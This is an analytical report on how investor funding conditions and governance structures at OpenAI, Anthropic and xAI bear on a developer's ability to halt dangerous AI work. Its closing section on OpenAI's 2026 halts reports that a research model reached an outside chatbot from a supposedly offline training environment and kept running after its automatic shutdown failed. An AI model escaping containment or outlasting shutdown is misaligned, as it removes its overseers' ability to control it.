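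The attorneys general's authority over charities no longer covers every decision of the business, but they may supervise OpenAI more actively than before. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could in principle step in if the SSC failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

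Outsiders can check very little of this. When Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026, it rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on another eight, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It saw possible noncompliance on three, including the mission-only rule, for which it cited the Hugging Face incident. The group campaigned against the restructuring and may be inclined to suspect OpenAI, but even a neutral reviewer would have had to guess about much of the list.

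Enforcement also depends on politics. Both attorneys general are elected, and Obsolete cited reports that OpenAI executives had privately raised the possibility of leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Still, the supervision seems to have some force. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Bonta's office announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026.

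### Better than the first plan, worse than the old structure

In November 2025, shortly after the recapitalization, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The first judgement compares the outcome with that plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any minority shareholder. The second compares it with the old structure, which gave the nonprofit full control of management.

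*Not For Private Gain* compared six governance safeguards across the three arrangements. The old structure had all six, and the first plan guaranteed none. The final version kept two: the commitment to a board with an independent majority and the Charter's promise to stop competing and assist. The priority of the mission over profit, the nonprofit's control, and supervision by the attorneys general survived in a narrower form, but the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI.

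The group considered the mission's priority in safety decisions the most important concession. That seems right for anyone mainly concerned about dangerous releases. Someone who cares more about how OpenAI distributes the wealth from AGI or uses its political influence has much less reason to be satisfied, because the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps and the strict duty does not clearly cover lobbying.

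### Giving up the Class N stock

The California Attorney General's memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to surrender the Class N stock. The nonprofit keeps its right to appoint directors and its six approval rights only while it holds that stock. A future investor could therefore make surrendering the stock a condition of funding, as SoftBank did with the removal of the return caps. No investor is publicly known to have asked for this.

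The nonprofit would have to give California at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to any of four things:

- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The list does not explicitly include surrendering the stock. Doing so would very likely count as a change of control, but the memorandum does not define that term.

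An attorney general who objected after receiving notice would have no veto; they would have to persuade the nonprofit's board or go to court. Twenty-one days is a short time to prepare, given that Jennings's review of the 2025 restructuring took more than a year. The memorandum helps a little by treating a notice that lacks required information as not yet filed. California can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

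The more serious weakness is the timing of the notice. Suppose an investor agrees in January to pay $40 billion, half of it only if the nonprofit gives up its Class N stock by December. If the new shares carry no vote on electing directors, the PBC can probably sign this contract without the nonprofit's formal approval. The nonprofit must notify California 21 days before it consents to give up the stock, and it might not consent until November. By then OpenAI may have spent months planning around the money, and the attorney general would have to decide whether to object with $20 billion at stake. Officials would probably have heard of the deal earlier, through their quarterly meetings or the press, but the notice rule does not ensure that.

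The nonprofit's directors would also have to justify the surrender as serving the mission, and presumably obtain a fair price. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a severe critic of the restructuring, estimated that control alone was worth 20% to 40% of the company, according to Obsolete. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, that would be $250 billion to $500 billion. His estimate may well be much too high, but even a tenth of it would make this an expensive condition.

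The SSC's approval right could outlast the Class N stock, because it comes from a contract between the PBC and the nonprofit, and the memorandum does not tie it to the stock. The mission-only rule is more vulnerable, because it depends on the nonprofit's right to block amendments to that part of the PBC's certificate. The duty to notify California is also vulnerable. It applies when the nonprofit is about to consent to something, and without the stock the nonprofit may have nothing left to consent to.

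An investor who mainly feared delayed releases might not need the nonprofit to give up its Class N stock, because the nonprofit could agree to narrow the SSC's authority instead. The memorandum requires "advance notice" to the attorney general of any material change to that authority, but sets no minimum number of days.

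## Conditions tied to a stock market listing or a milestone

By the start of 2026, OpenAI had replaced its capped interests with ordinary shares, as SoftBank's 2025 condition required. On February 27, 2026, Amazon, the largest investor in the next round, agreed to invest $15 billion at the end of March and another $35 billion if OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares on a US stock market.

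Outsiders can read far more of this agreement than of SoftBank's 2025 contract, because Amazon filed the text with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Amazon removed some passages before filing, including the definition of the milestones.

### When Amazon had to pay

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) treats the two sums separately. The $15 billion was due on March 31, subject to closing conditions. The $35 billion came under its own contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), which provided for three situations:

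- Before a listing, Amazon could buy some or all of the shares whenever it liked.
- If OpenAI met a milestone, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares five business days after OpenAI notified it.
- If OpenAI planned a listing, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares four weeks after OpenAI's notice, or five business days after OpenAI published its registration statement (the document that describes the company to investors), whichever was later.

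The commitment would expire on December 31, 2028. If none of this had happened by then, Amazon would owe nothing beyond the first $15 billion.

According to Amazon's summary, its duty to pay arises when OpenAI completes a listing, but under the contract Amazon would normally have paid earlier. OpenAI had to give at least six weeks' notice of a listing. For example, if it gave notice on March 1 of a listing on April 12 and published its registration statement by March 22, Amazon would owe the money on March 29. The public text of the contract contains no right to a refund if the listing then fell through.

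The share numbers in the contract imply a price of about $688 for both instalments. Suppose the shares had risen to $1,000 by 2027. Amazon could still have bought the remaining 50.9 million shares for $35 billion, although they would have been worth $50.9 billion. If they had fallen to $400, they would have been worth only $20.4 billion, and Amazon could have kept its money and waited for the commitment to expire. But if OpenAI had listed or met a milestone in the meantime, Amazon would have had to pay the $35 billion anyway. (The contract adjusts the terms if OpenAI sells new shares more cheaply, which could have reduced the loss.)

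The listing condition protected OpenAI as well as Amazon. OpenAI could have gone public in a bad market and required Amazon to pay February's price at a time when other investors would have been hardest to find.

### What could cancel the commitment

OpenAI and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, signed a joint collaboration agreement on the same day as the investment agreement. It makes services using OpenAI's models available to Amazon and its cloud customers. If the collaboration agreement ends, Amazon no longer has to pay whatever remains of the $35 billion. GeekWire pointed out that the collaboration agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know who could end it or on what grounds.

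Amazon and OpenAI also expanded an existing $38 billion cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years, according to their joint announcement. The expansion includes about two gigawatts of computing capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. OpenAI was therefore promising to spend twice what Amazon was investing in it.

Amazon could apparently also delay payment during a "Specified Event". Amazon removed the definition, but other clauses show that the event can begin and later end, and that OpenAI had to report it within two business days of senior management learning of it. If the event began before a listing and was still going on 12 months afterwards, the commitment would lapse. A lawsuit by Microsoft over the Amazon deal or a government investigation would fit this description, but both are guesses.

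### Was the milestone artificial general intelligence?

Two days before the signing, The Information reported that the $35 billion would depend on a stock market listing or on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone. Reuters repeated the report but could not verify it, and the companies were still negotiating at the time. The Financial Times also identified the milestone as AGI, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

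The public parts of Amazon's filings do not mention AGI. The 8-K refers to "specified milestones" in the plural, so AGI may have been one of several, perhaps alongside a revenue target.

Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That rules out deals that end when AGI arrives, as parts of Microsoft's once would have, but it is compatible with a clause under which Amazon pays when AGI arrives. GeekWire took the remark as a sign that the Amazon contract had no AGI clause at all.

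The joint announcement is slightly better evidence against an AGI milestone, because the companies expected the $35 billion "in the coming months". That timing fits a listing or a modest commercial target better than it fits AGI, though OpenAI's executives may have thought AGI was also close. On balance, the draft contract probably included an AGI milestone, and the signed version may well have kept it. How the companies defined AGI for this purpose is unknown.

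### Amazon paid without waiting

Amazon completed the investment within about five months. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* gives the amounts from Amazon's quarterly filing of July 31, 2026:

| Period | Amazon's payment |
|---|---|
| First quarter | $15 billion |
| Second quarter | $13.7 billion |
| After June 30 | $21.3 billion |

Amazon did not explain why it had paid. OpenAI had not listed its shares, so either it had met a milestone or Amazon had used its right to buy early.

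The amounts are strong evidence that Amazon used its early-purchase right. A milestone would have obliged it to buy all the remaining shares at once, whereas the early-purchase right let it buy any portion. In the second quarter, Amazon bought well under half of what remained. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the contract also provided for partial purchases when the law allowed only some of the shares to change hands, and Amazon removed a phrase from the milestone clause. A milestone in July could also account for the last $21.3 billion.

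The Financial Times, however, reported that neither trigger had occurred. 张's summary of that report on a Chinese financial news site, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, adds that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated their cloud contract in April. Until then, Microsoft had almost exclusive control of OpenAI's cloud services and had considered legal action over the Amazon deal. Publicly, though, Microsoft had said in a joint statement with OpenAI in February that their agreements had always contemplated partnerships of this kind.

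If this account is right, Amazon was waiting for something that neither published trigger covers. Microsoft's position affected the timing more than a listing or a milestone did. Its consent had also been essential to the 2025 recapitalization.

Amazon had little financial reason to pay early. Its price was fixed, so it would have lost nothing by waiting if OpenAI's value rose, and might have avoided a bad purchase if the value fell. Its interests as a supplier better explain the early payment. Amazon wants AI developers to use Trainium and wants to offer their models to its cloud customers, and OpenAI would presumably spend some of the $35 billion on Amazon's computers. A supplier with that much business at stake may choose not to enforce a condition on its customer.

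### SoftBank's and Nvidia's instalments

SoftBank and Nvidia each committed $30 billion to the same round. Both planned to pay in three instalments over the year, according to the report that Reuters relayed. Neither Reuters nor the capital markets magazine IFR (2026) mentions that either investor made payment conditional on a listing, a milestone or a restructuring.

These instalments are tranches, but a payment date alone is not a funding condition, because OpenAI doesn't have to achieve anything for the date to arrive. With ordinary shares now available, SoftBank apparently asked for no condition like the one it set in 2025.

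IFR reported that Nvidia's investment was part of a commitment by OpenAI to buy more of Nvidia's chips. Amazon and Nvidia together accounted for $80 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI first announced, so nearly three-quarters of the money came from companies that sell it computing power. The only part with a publicly known listing or milestone condition is $35 billion from Amazon, just under a third of the total.

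### Where OpenAI's listing stands

OpenAI is still private and now expects to be ready to list in 2027. It filed confidentially with the SEC in June 2026, which started the regulator's review but did not commit the company to a listing date.

Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that OpenAI was considering delaying its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. SoftBank's share price fell on the news. SoftBank's instalments had no reported listing condition, but the company still had a lot at stake in whether OpenAI listed.

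In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). She described a listing as another way to raise money and said the $122 billion round had left the company plenty of room (金融界, 2026, *消息称OpenAI首席财务官告知员工*, citing CNBC).

In September, Altman was more cautious, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that market conditions were not the reason. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, discussed the delay in the context of growing public concern about AI. Amazon had paid in full by then, so OpenAI lost none of the $35 billion by waiting. Even if Amazon had withheld the money, a 2027 listing would have come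 well before the commitment expired.

The latest public estimate comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who told a Wall Street Journal conference on November 4 that the company expected to be ready in 2027, Kitson reported. That estimate does not commit OpenAI to a date, and the November funding round gives the company more freedom to wait.

### How the kinds of condition compare

Restructuring, listing and milestone conditions require very different things of a developer. Who can check a milestone depends largely on whether it is commercial or technical.

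| Condition | What the developer must do | Whose cooperation it needs | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | Change its ownership claims, legal form or governing bodies | Existing investors and sometimes state officials | Largely anyone, from public documents |
| Listing | Publish its accounts and let the public trade its shares | The SEC, a stock exchange and buyers for the shares | Anyone |
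| Commercial milestone | Reach a target such as revenue or number of users | Customers | The investor, if it can inspect the company's records |
| Technical milestone | Build a system with a specified ability | Suppliers of money and computing power | The two parties, or experts they appoint |

A restructuring creates a public record because other parties must agree to it. For example, the California Attorney General's public memorandum requires the PBC to have the same mission as the nonprofit. SoftBank's full contract remained private, but outsiders could see that OpenAI had completed a recapitalization and could argue about its terms.

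A listing is even easier to verify, and it reveals much more about the company. It also overlaps with restructuring, because it changes what investors own. Amazon's preferred shares would convert into common stock, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, and Amazon expects the customary lock-up, a period after the listing when existing shareholders cannot sell. The developer chooses when to apply for a listing but does not control public demand for its shares.

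The two sides can usually agree on whether a company has met a commercial milestone, but it is hard to forecast when it will. In late July 2026, ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users, seven months later than OpenAI had projected, according to PYMNTS. If an investor had tied a tranche of funding to that projection, OpenAI would have missed the deadline even though ChatGPT was one of the fastest-growing internet applications ever.

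Technical milestones are the hardest to verify, and AGI is an extreme case. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the same model outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Amazon's contract made OpenAI responsible for giving notice that it had met a milestone, so OpenAI itself would have announced an achievement that entitled it to as much as $35 billion. Amazon could have disputed the announcement before a judge in Delaware, since both companies had waived a jury. The removed definition may have named an expert panel, as OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft did for AGI declarations, but the public text doesn't mention one.

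Amazon would have had a reason to contest a milestone only if it regretted the price. With OpenAI's shares worth more than $688, both companies would have gained from agreeing that OpenAI had met the milestone, even if the evidence was doubtful. They could also have changed or waived it by written agreement, and the contract gives nobody else the right to enforce it.

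## Developers that raised capital under other structures: Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic has raised more money than OpenAI despite its unconventional structure. It is a public benefit corporation, and a trust with no financial stake in it elects most of its board. Amazon and Google together hold more than a quarter of its stock but have no vote on ordinary matters. Anthropic's fundraising suggests that large investors do not generally insist on a conventional company, although OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many investors had declined to fund OpenAI because of its structure.

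### How much Anthropic raised

Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion. After the November listing, Anthropic (2026) put the final size of its public offering at $93.5 billion, up from $81.3 billion because the banks running the sale used an option to buy more shares. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the offering price.

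Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $141 billion raised before the listing. The IPO brings the total to almost $260 billion. OpenAI's four rounds since October 2024 total about $181 billion.

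### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to help hold the company to its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust owns one special share, which carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove most of the directors.

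Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing explicitly denies trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

The trust gained its power in stages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step would come with time or when Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. An investment could therefore help end the stockholders' majority on the board.

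*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. For much of that time, it did not have a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, lists the directors as of early October. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, and holders of voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had three directors and one seat it had not filled since a resignation in May. With the board split three to three, the chief executive could normally break a tie.

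The trust could have solved this problem by filling the seat, but a second limit may be harder to remove. Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If someone outside the trust can withhold that approval, the trust can count on only three of seven seats.

### What Amazon and Google received

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner, who cited the final prospectus. At the offer price, each stake was worth roughly $200 billion. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon's and Google's shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares, but no votes except where the law requires them. Anthropic calls these shares Class N, a name OpenAI uses for the different shares that let its nonprofit appoint directors.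 If Amazon sold its stake to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would convert into voting shares.

In 2019, Microsoft could block a merger or a change of structure at OpenAI, which gave it much more power there than Amazon and Google had at Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's venture investors also had more power than Amazon and Google. loops found that earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders to approve certain matters, which were listed in a private agreement.

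Suppliers can influence Anthropic without holding votes, because contracts determine when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that these contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### The founders' share

People who bought shares in the listing got votes, but these rarely affect the outcome. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that, before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new structure that gave its seven co-founders voting control. The founders hold one special share through a company they own together. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders would win these votes even if every other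 voting shareholder opposed them, and issuing more stock does not reduce their percentage.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote splits in the same proportion as the ordinary votes. For example, if 60% of the ordinary votes favour a proposal, the founders' share also splits 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. Outside investors can therefore decide a question only when the founders are divided.

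The special share has no claim on profits. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Giving away that equity would not reduce the founders' voting power.

That power ends if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. A hostile investor would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority of that board, even if the trust no longer elected anyone. The trust's own power has no expiry date.

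### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, however, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not give the percentages.

loops looked for such an override in the charter of September 2026 and did not find one. The charter did allow the trust's special share to become an ordinary share, but only if the trust agreed and several classes of stockholders also approved by a supermajority. The override is therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October.

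Mowshowitz concluded from the listing filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees get a class of shares with votes only on limited matters. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so they probably cannot remove the trust on their own. This structure protects the trust much better from investors than from management. The trust's exposure to management is a serious weakness in a body meant to hold managers to the company's purpose, but there is no sign that investors asked for it.

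### Conditions about chips

Anthropic's investors have attached conditions to their funding. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached certain milestones. It paid $2.5 billion of this early, at the listing, and that payment counts toward the first $2.5 billion due under the milestones. Google had offered another $20 billion subject to conditions, and its purchase of about $10 billion in the listing halved that amount. Amazon's total commitment was up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page written for investors.

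Zinner, Lichtenberg and Reuters describe the filing without mentioning any investment that depended on a change to Anthropic's governance. They could have missed one in a long prospectus, especially if it came from an older private contract. But a company that lists its shares has to disclose its important contracts, and a condition like SoftBank's would have attracted attention. Anthropic probably never accepted such a condition for any large investment.

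The only known change to its governance around the listing reduced investors' influence. Existing shareholders evidently approved the founders' share, but they had a strong reason to, because the listing would let them sell their stock on a public market.

### How far the comparison goes

Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation and sold uncapped shares, so its investors had no cap to remove. Its experience is useful evidence about control rights but very weak evidence about whether OpenAI could have kept its return caps.

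OpenAI and Anthropic differ even on control. OpenAI's nonprofit board managed the business itself until 2025 and once dismissed the chief executive. Anthropic's trust only chooses directors and has no public record of opposing management. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Investors may have accepted the trust because they expect little trouble from it.

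When OpenAI agreed to SoftBank's terms in March 2025, Anthropic was announcing a $3.5 billion round, less than a tenth of the size of the SoftBank deal. Anthropic raised its largest sums in 2026, when its revenue was growing very quickly and it could presumably choose among investors. OpenAI might have met more resistance to an unusual structure in 2025 than Anthropic did a year later.

Five of the seven companies that invested in Anthropic's private sale already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so they gain from its growth whether or not they can vote. The public offering is a better test of whether investors will accept little voting power, because most of the buyers had no such business with Anthropic. They bought $93.5 billion of shares even though the filing warned them that they generally could not affect the outcome of any shareholder vote.

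Weak voting rights are no longer unusual, however. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with an average of about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors are used to founders who keep most of the votes, but they also accepted a trust that elects most of the board, an arrangement they have much less experience with.

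### xAI dropped its public benefit status

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024.

Later that May, xAI announced a $6 billion funding round. Given the timing, investors may have asked for the change in private, but none is publicly known to have made it a condition. Such a condition would also have been odd, since other investors later put so much money into Anthropic and OpenAI as PBCs. Musk and his managers more likely wanted the change themselves, which suggests that a developer can abandon a commitment to public benefit without investors requiring it.

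### Which features investors refuse

| Company | Limit on returns | Who elects most directors | Structural change that investors are known to have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI before October 2025 | Caps | The nonprofit | Removing the caps |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | None | The nonprofit | None |
| Anthropic | None | The trust | None |
| xAI after May 2024 | None | Shareholders | None |

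Investors have funded public benefit corporations, bought shares without votes, and accepted boards elected by others. They have also accepted large holdings for public purposes. OpenAI's nonprofit received 26% of the company, and Anthropic put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund. The only feature investors are known to have made a developer remove is the cap on returns, along with the unfamiliar profit claims attached to it.

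Price probably explains much of this. An investor who dislikes having no vote can offer less for each share and still collect the full gain if the company does well, but an investor with capped returns loses any gain above the cap, whatever the share price.

Investors may well have paid less for Anthropic's shares because of its structure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that PBC status could cause some of them to discount the stock. The shares sold above their proposed price range, so a severe discount seems unlikely, but nobody can observe what they would have sold for if Anthropic were an ordinary company. At a 10% higher price, Anthropic would have raised about $9 billion more from the shares it sold to the public. That would be a considerable cost, but Anthropic could bear it because it raised over $90 billion.

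Microsoft accepted a cap on its returns from a $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023, when the company had a clear lead. By 2025 investors could buy uncapped shares in Anthropic or xAI instead, so OpenAI was asking them to accept a limit that its competitors did not impose. Caps might have been easier to keep if the other developers had adopted them too.

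## What funding conditions imply for halting

Whether a developer halts when it finds a danger depends on whether it is allowed to, whether it can afford to, and whether the people in charge want to. Funding conditions mostly affect the last two. None of the conditions made public so far forbids a halt, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can withhold an OpenAI release however much money depends on it. But the committee may be more reluctant to use that power if doing so could cost the company billions of dollars.

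### The expected cost of a halt

A halt does not automatically forfeit conditional money, because the developer may still meet the condition on time. The cost depends on how much the halt lowers the chance of that:

expected cost of a halt = (money at stake × fall in the chance of meeting the condition on time) + (refundable money × fall in the chance of avoiding a refund)

OpenAI was most exposed in the autumn of 2025, when two funding rounds depended on the same recapitalization. Up to $20 billion of the SoftBank round was at stake, and the 2024 investors could reclaim $6.6 billion if OpenAI missed their later deadline. Assume that a halt would have lowered the chance of meeting each deadline by ten percentage points, say from 90% to 80%. (The ten points are an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, not an estimate.)

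- Money that investors could withhold: $20 billion × 10% = $2 billion
- Money that investors could reclaim: $6.6 billion × 10% = $0.66 billion

The expected cost is $2.66 billion, about as much as OpenAI spent every four weeks in 2025. Lost sales and idle computers would add to that.

The true figure was probably lower. If co-investors had still put in their $10 billion, the first term would fall to $1 billion. The 2024 investors' deadline was almost a year away, so a halt of a few weeks would be unlikely to lower the chance of meeting it by as much as ten percentage points. If the chance fell by two points instead, the second term would be $0.13 billion.

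The formula also counts cash rather than loss, which would have been smaller if OpenAI could have sold the same shares to someone else.

A halt might even have made OpenAI more likely to restructure on time. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to object to its plan, and a halt would have given them some evidence that the nonprofit took safety seriously. Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI also needed, might have reacted less favourably.

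An expected cost of $2.66 billion should not deter a board that thinks a model could cause a catastrophe. It could matter more to decisions about lesser harms, which the SSC also considers. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that it was concerned with the whole range of safety and security issues in widely used AI systems, not only existential ones.

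### How the kind of condition changes the cost

| Condition | Withheld release | Training pause of limited length | Open-ended stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | Little effect | Little effect | Could unsettle the investors whose consent the developer needs |
| Listing | Could lower the share price | Could delay the listing | Could prevent the listing |
| Commercial milestone | Direct effect if the target depends on the new model | Small effect at first, because existing models still sell | Growing effect as competitors improve |
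| Technical milestone | No effect if an unreleased model counts | Direct effect, especially near the deadline | The developer will almost certainly miss it |

A restructuring condition has nothing to do with models, so a halt affects it only through other people's decisions. Existing investors have to agree on how many new shares each old claim is worth. Withholding a release would probably have little effect on those terms, but an open-ended stop could reopen the whole negotiation because nobody would know when the company would start growing again.

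A technical milestone is affected directly, and the cost depends heavily on timing. Suppose an investor owes a developer $10 billion if it builds a model that passes an agreed test by December 31, and the developer has an 80% chance of succeeding. A one-month pause in January might lower that chance to 75%, at an expected cost of $500 million. The same pause in November might lower it to 30%, at a cost of $5 billion. An open-ended stop would cost nearly $8 billion in either month. (All these chances are invented.)

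A more specific problem with technical milestones is that progress towards them can itself be the reason to halt. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If an investor had promised funding once OpenAI built a model with exceptional programming skills, OpenAI might have become entitled to the money just when it had the most reason to stop.

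A developer that withholds a release would not necessarily lose a payment that depends on the model passing a test, since a finished model can pass without going on sale. A launch deadline is much harsher, because the developer can lose the whole payment by withholding the model past the date.

A listing condition allows more flexibility, because the developer chooses when to apply. Amazon's commitment to OpenAI ran until the end of 2028, so a pause of a few weeks would have left plenty of time to list. But a halt can lower the price of the company's shares. If a company worth $1 trillion sells new shares worth 5% of that, it raises $50 billion. If buyers pay 10% less because of a halt, it raises $5 billion less for the same shares. The formula omits this loss, because the company meets the listing condition in both cases.

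### Who bears the cost without return caps

OpenAI's old return caps would have protected investors from part of the cost of a halt if the company became extremely profitable. Suppose a halt lowers the total profits that OpenAI pays out from $1 trillion to $950 billion. Under the old payout order described in Musk's court filing, outside investors would have received their full $261 billion either way, and the nonprofit would have borne the entire $50 billion loss. With the ordinary shares issued in 2025, the nonprofit would lose 26% of that, or $13 billion, and the other shareholders would lose $37 billion.

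The comparison reverses if OpenAI is only moderately profitable. If a halt lowers total payouts from $200 billion to $190 billion, investors would have lost $9.8 billion under the old waterfall. With ordinary shares, investors and employees lose $7.4 billion, because the nonprofit now owns more of the profits at that level. (Both examples leave out the capped investments after 2023, later share sales, and the time value of money.)

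Removing the caps on returns gave investors more reason to oppose a halt, mainly in futures where OpenAI earns enormous profits. OpenAI is also likely to build the most powerful models in those futures, so the change matters more for safety than it would at an ordinary company. Employees' returns were also capped, so the change affects them too, and some of them decide whether to continue a training run.

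Investors cannot make OpenAI continue development, but its directors know that the company may need more money from investors. Some investors also try to influence what a developer says in public. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cited a report by The Information that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, but another Anthropic investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

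### How investors' money can make a halt easier

A developer with plenty of cash can halt for longer than one that needs next month's sales to pay its bills. OpenAI spent about $21 billion more than it took in during 2025. At that rate, the $22.5 billion that SoftBank paid in December would have covered the shortfall for nearly 13 months. Without it, OpenAI might have faced more pressure to release models quickly.

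A condition also stops binding the developer once it has been met. After OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025, a halt could no longer cause it to miss SoftBank's deadline or the one in the 2024 notes, so the expected cost in the formula fell to zero for both rounds. Someone worried that funding conditions discourage halting might therefore prefer a restructuring condition, which the company has to meet only once, to a series of launch deadlines.

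A training pause may help a developer serve its customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. If OpenAI can use some of its training computers to run ChatGPT, it can recover part of the cost of a pause. It would recover much less from an open-ended stop, since customers would eventually move to better models.

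The strength of these arguments depends on how much of the money the developer has already promised to others. Cash that OpenAI owes to suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon cannot pay for a long halt. A large investment makes a halt more affordable only if the company doesn't increase its fixed costs by as much.

### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first halts followed the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring.

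| What OpenAI halted | Kind of halt | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Training pause | Two weeks, after the July incident |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Training pause with no announced end date | Restarted August 28 |
| Astra | Delayed release | Slowed by August 7, released September 3 |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training pause with no announced end date | September 20 to October 1 |
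| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld release | Announced September 28 |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date for the largest run and says some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release, 27 days after the company had said it was slowing the model down. It is unclear when Astra would otherwise have come out.

The September pause began after a research model reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided to start a new run rather than resume training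 that model, so it also gave up some of the work it had paid for.

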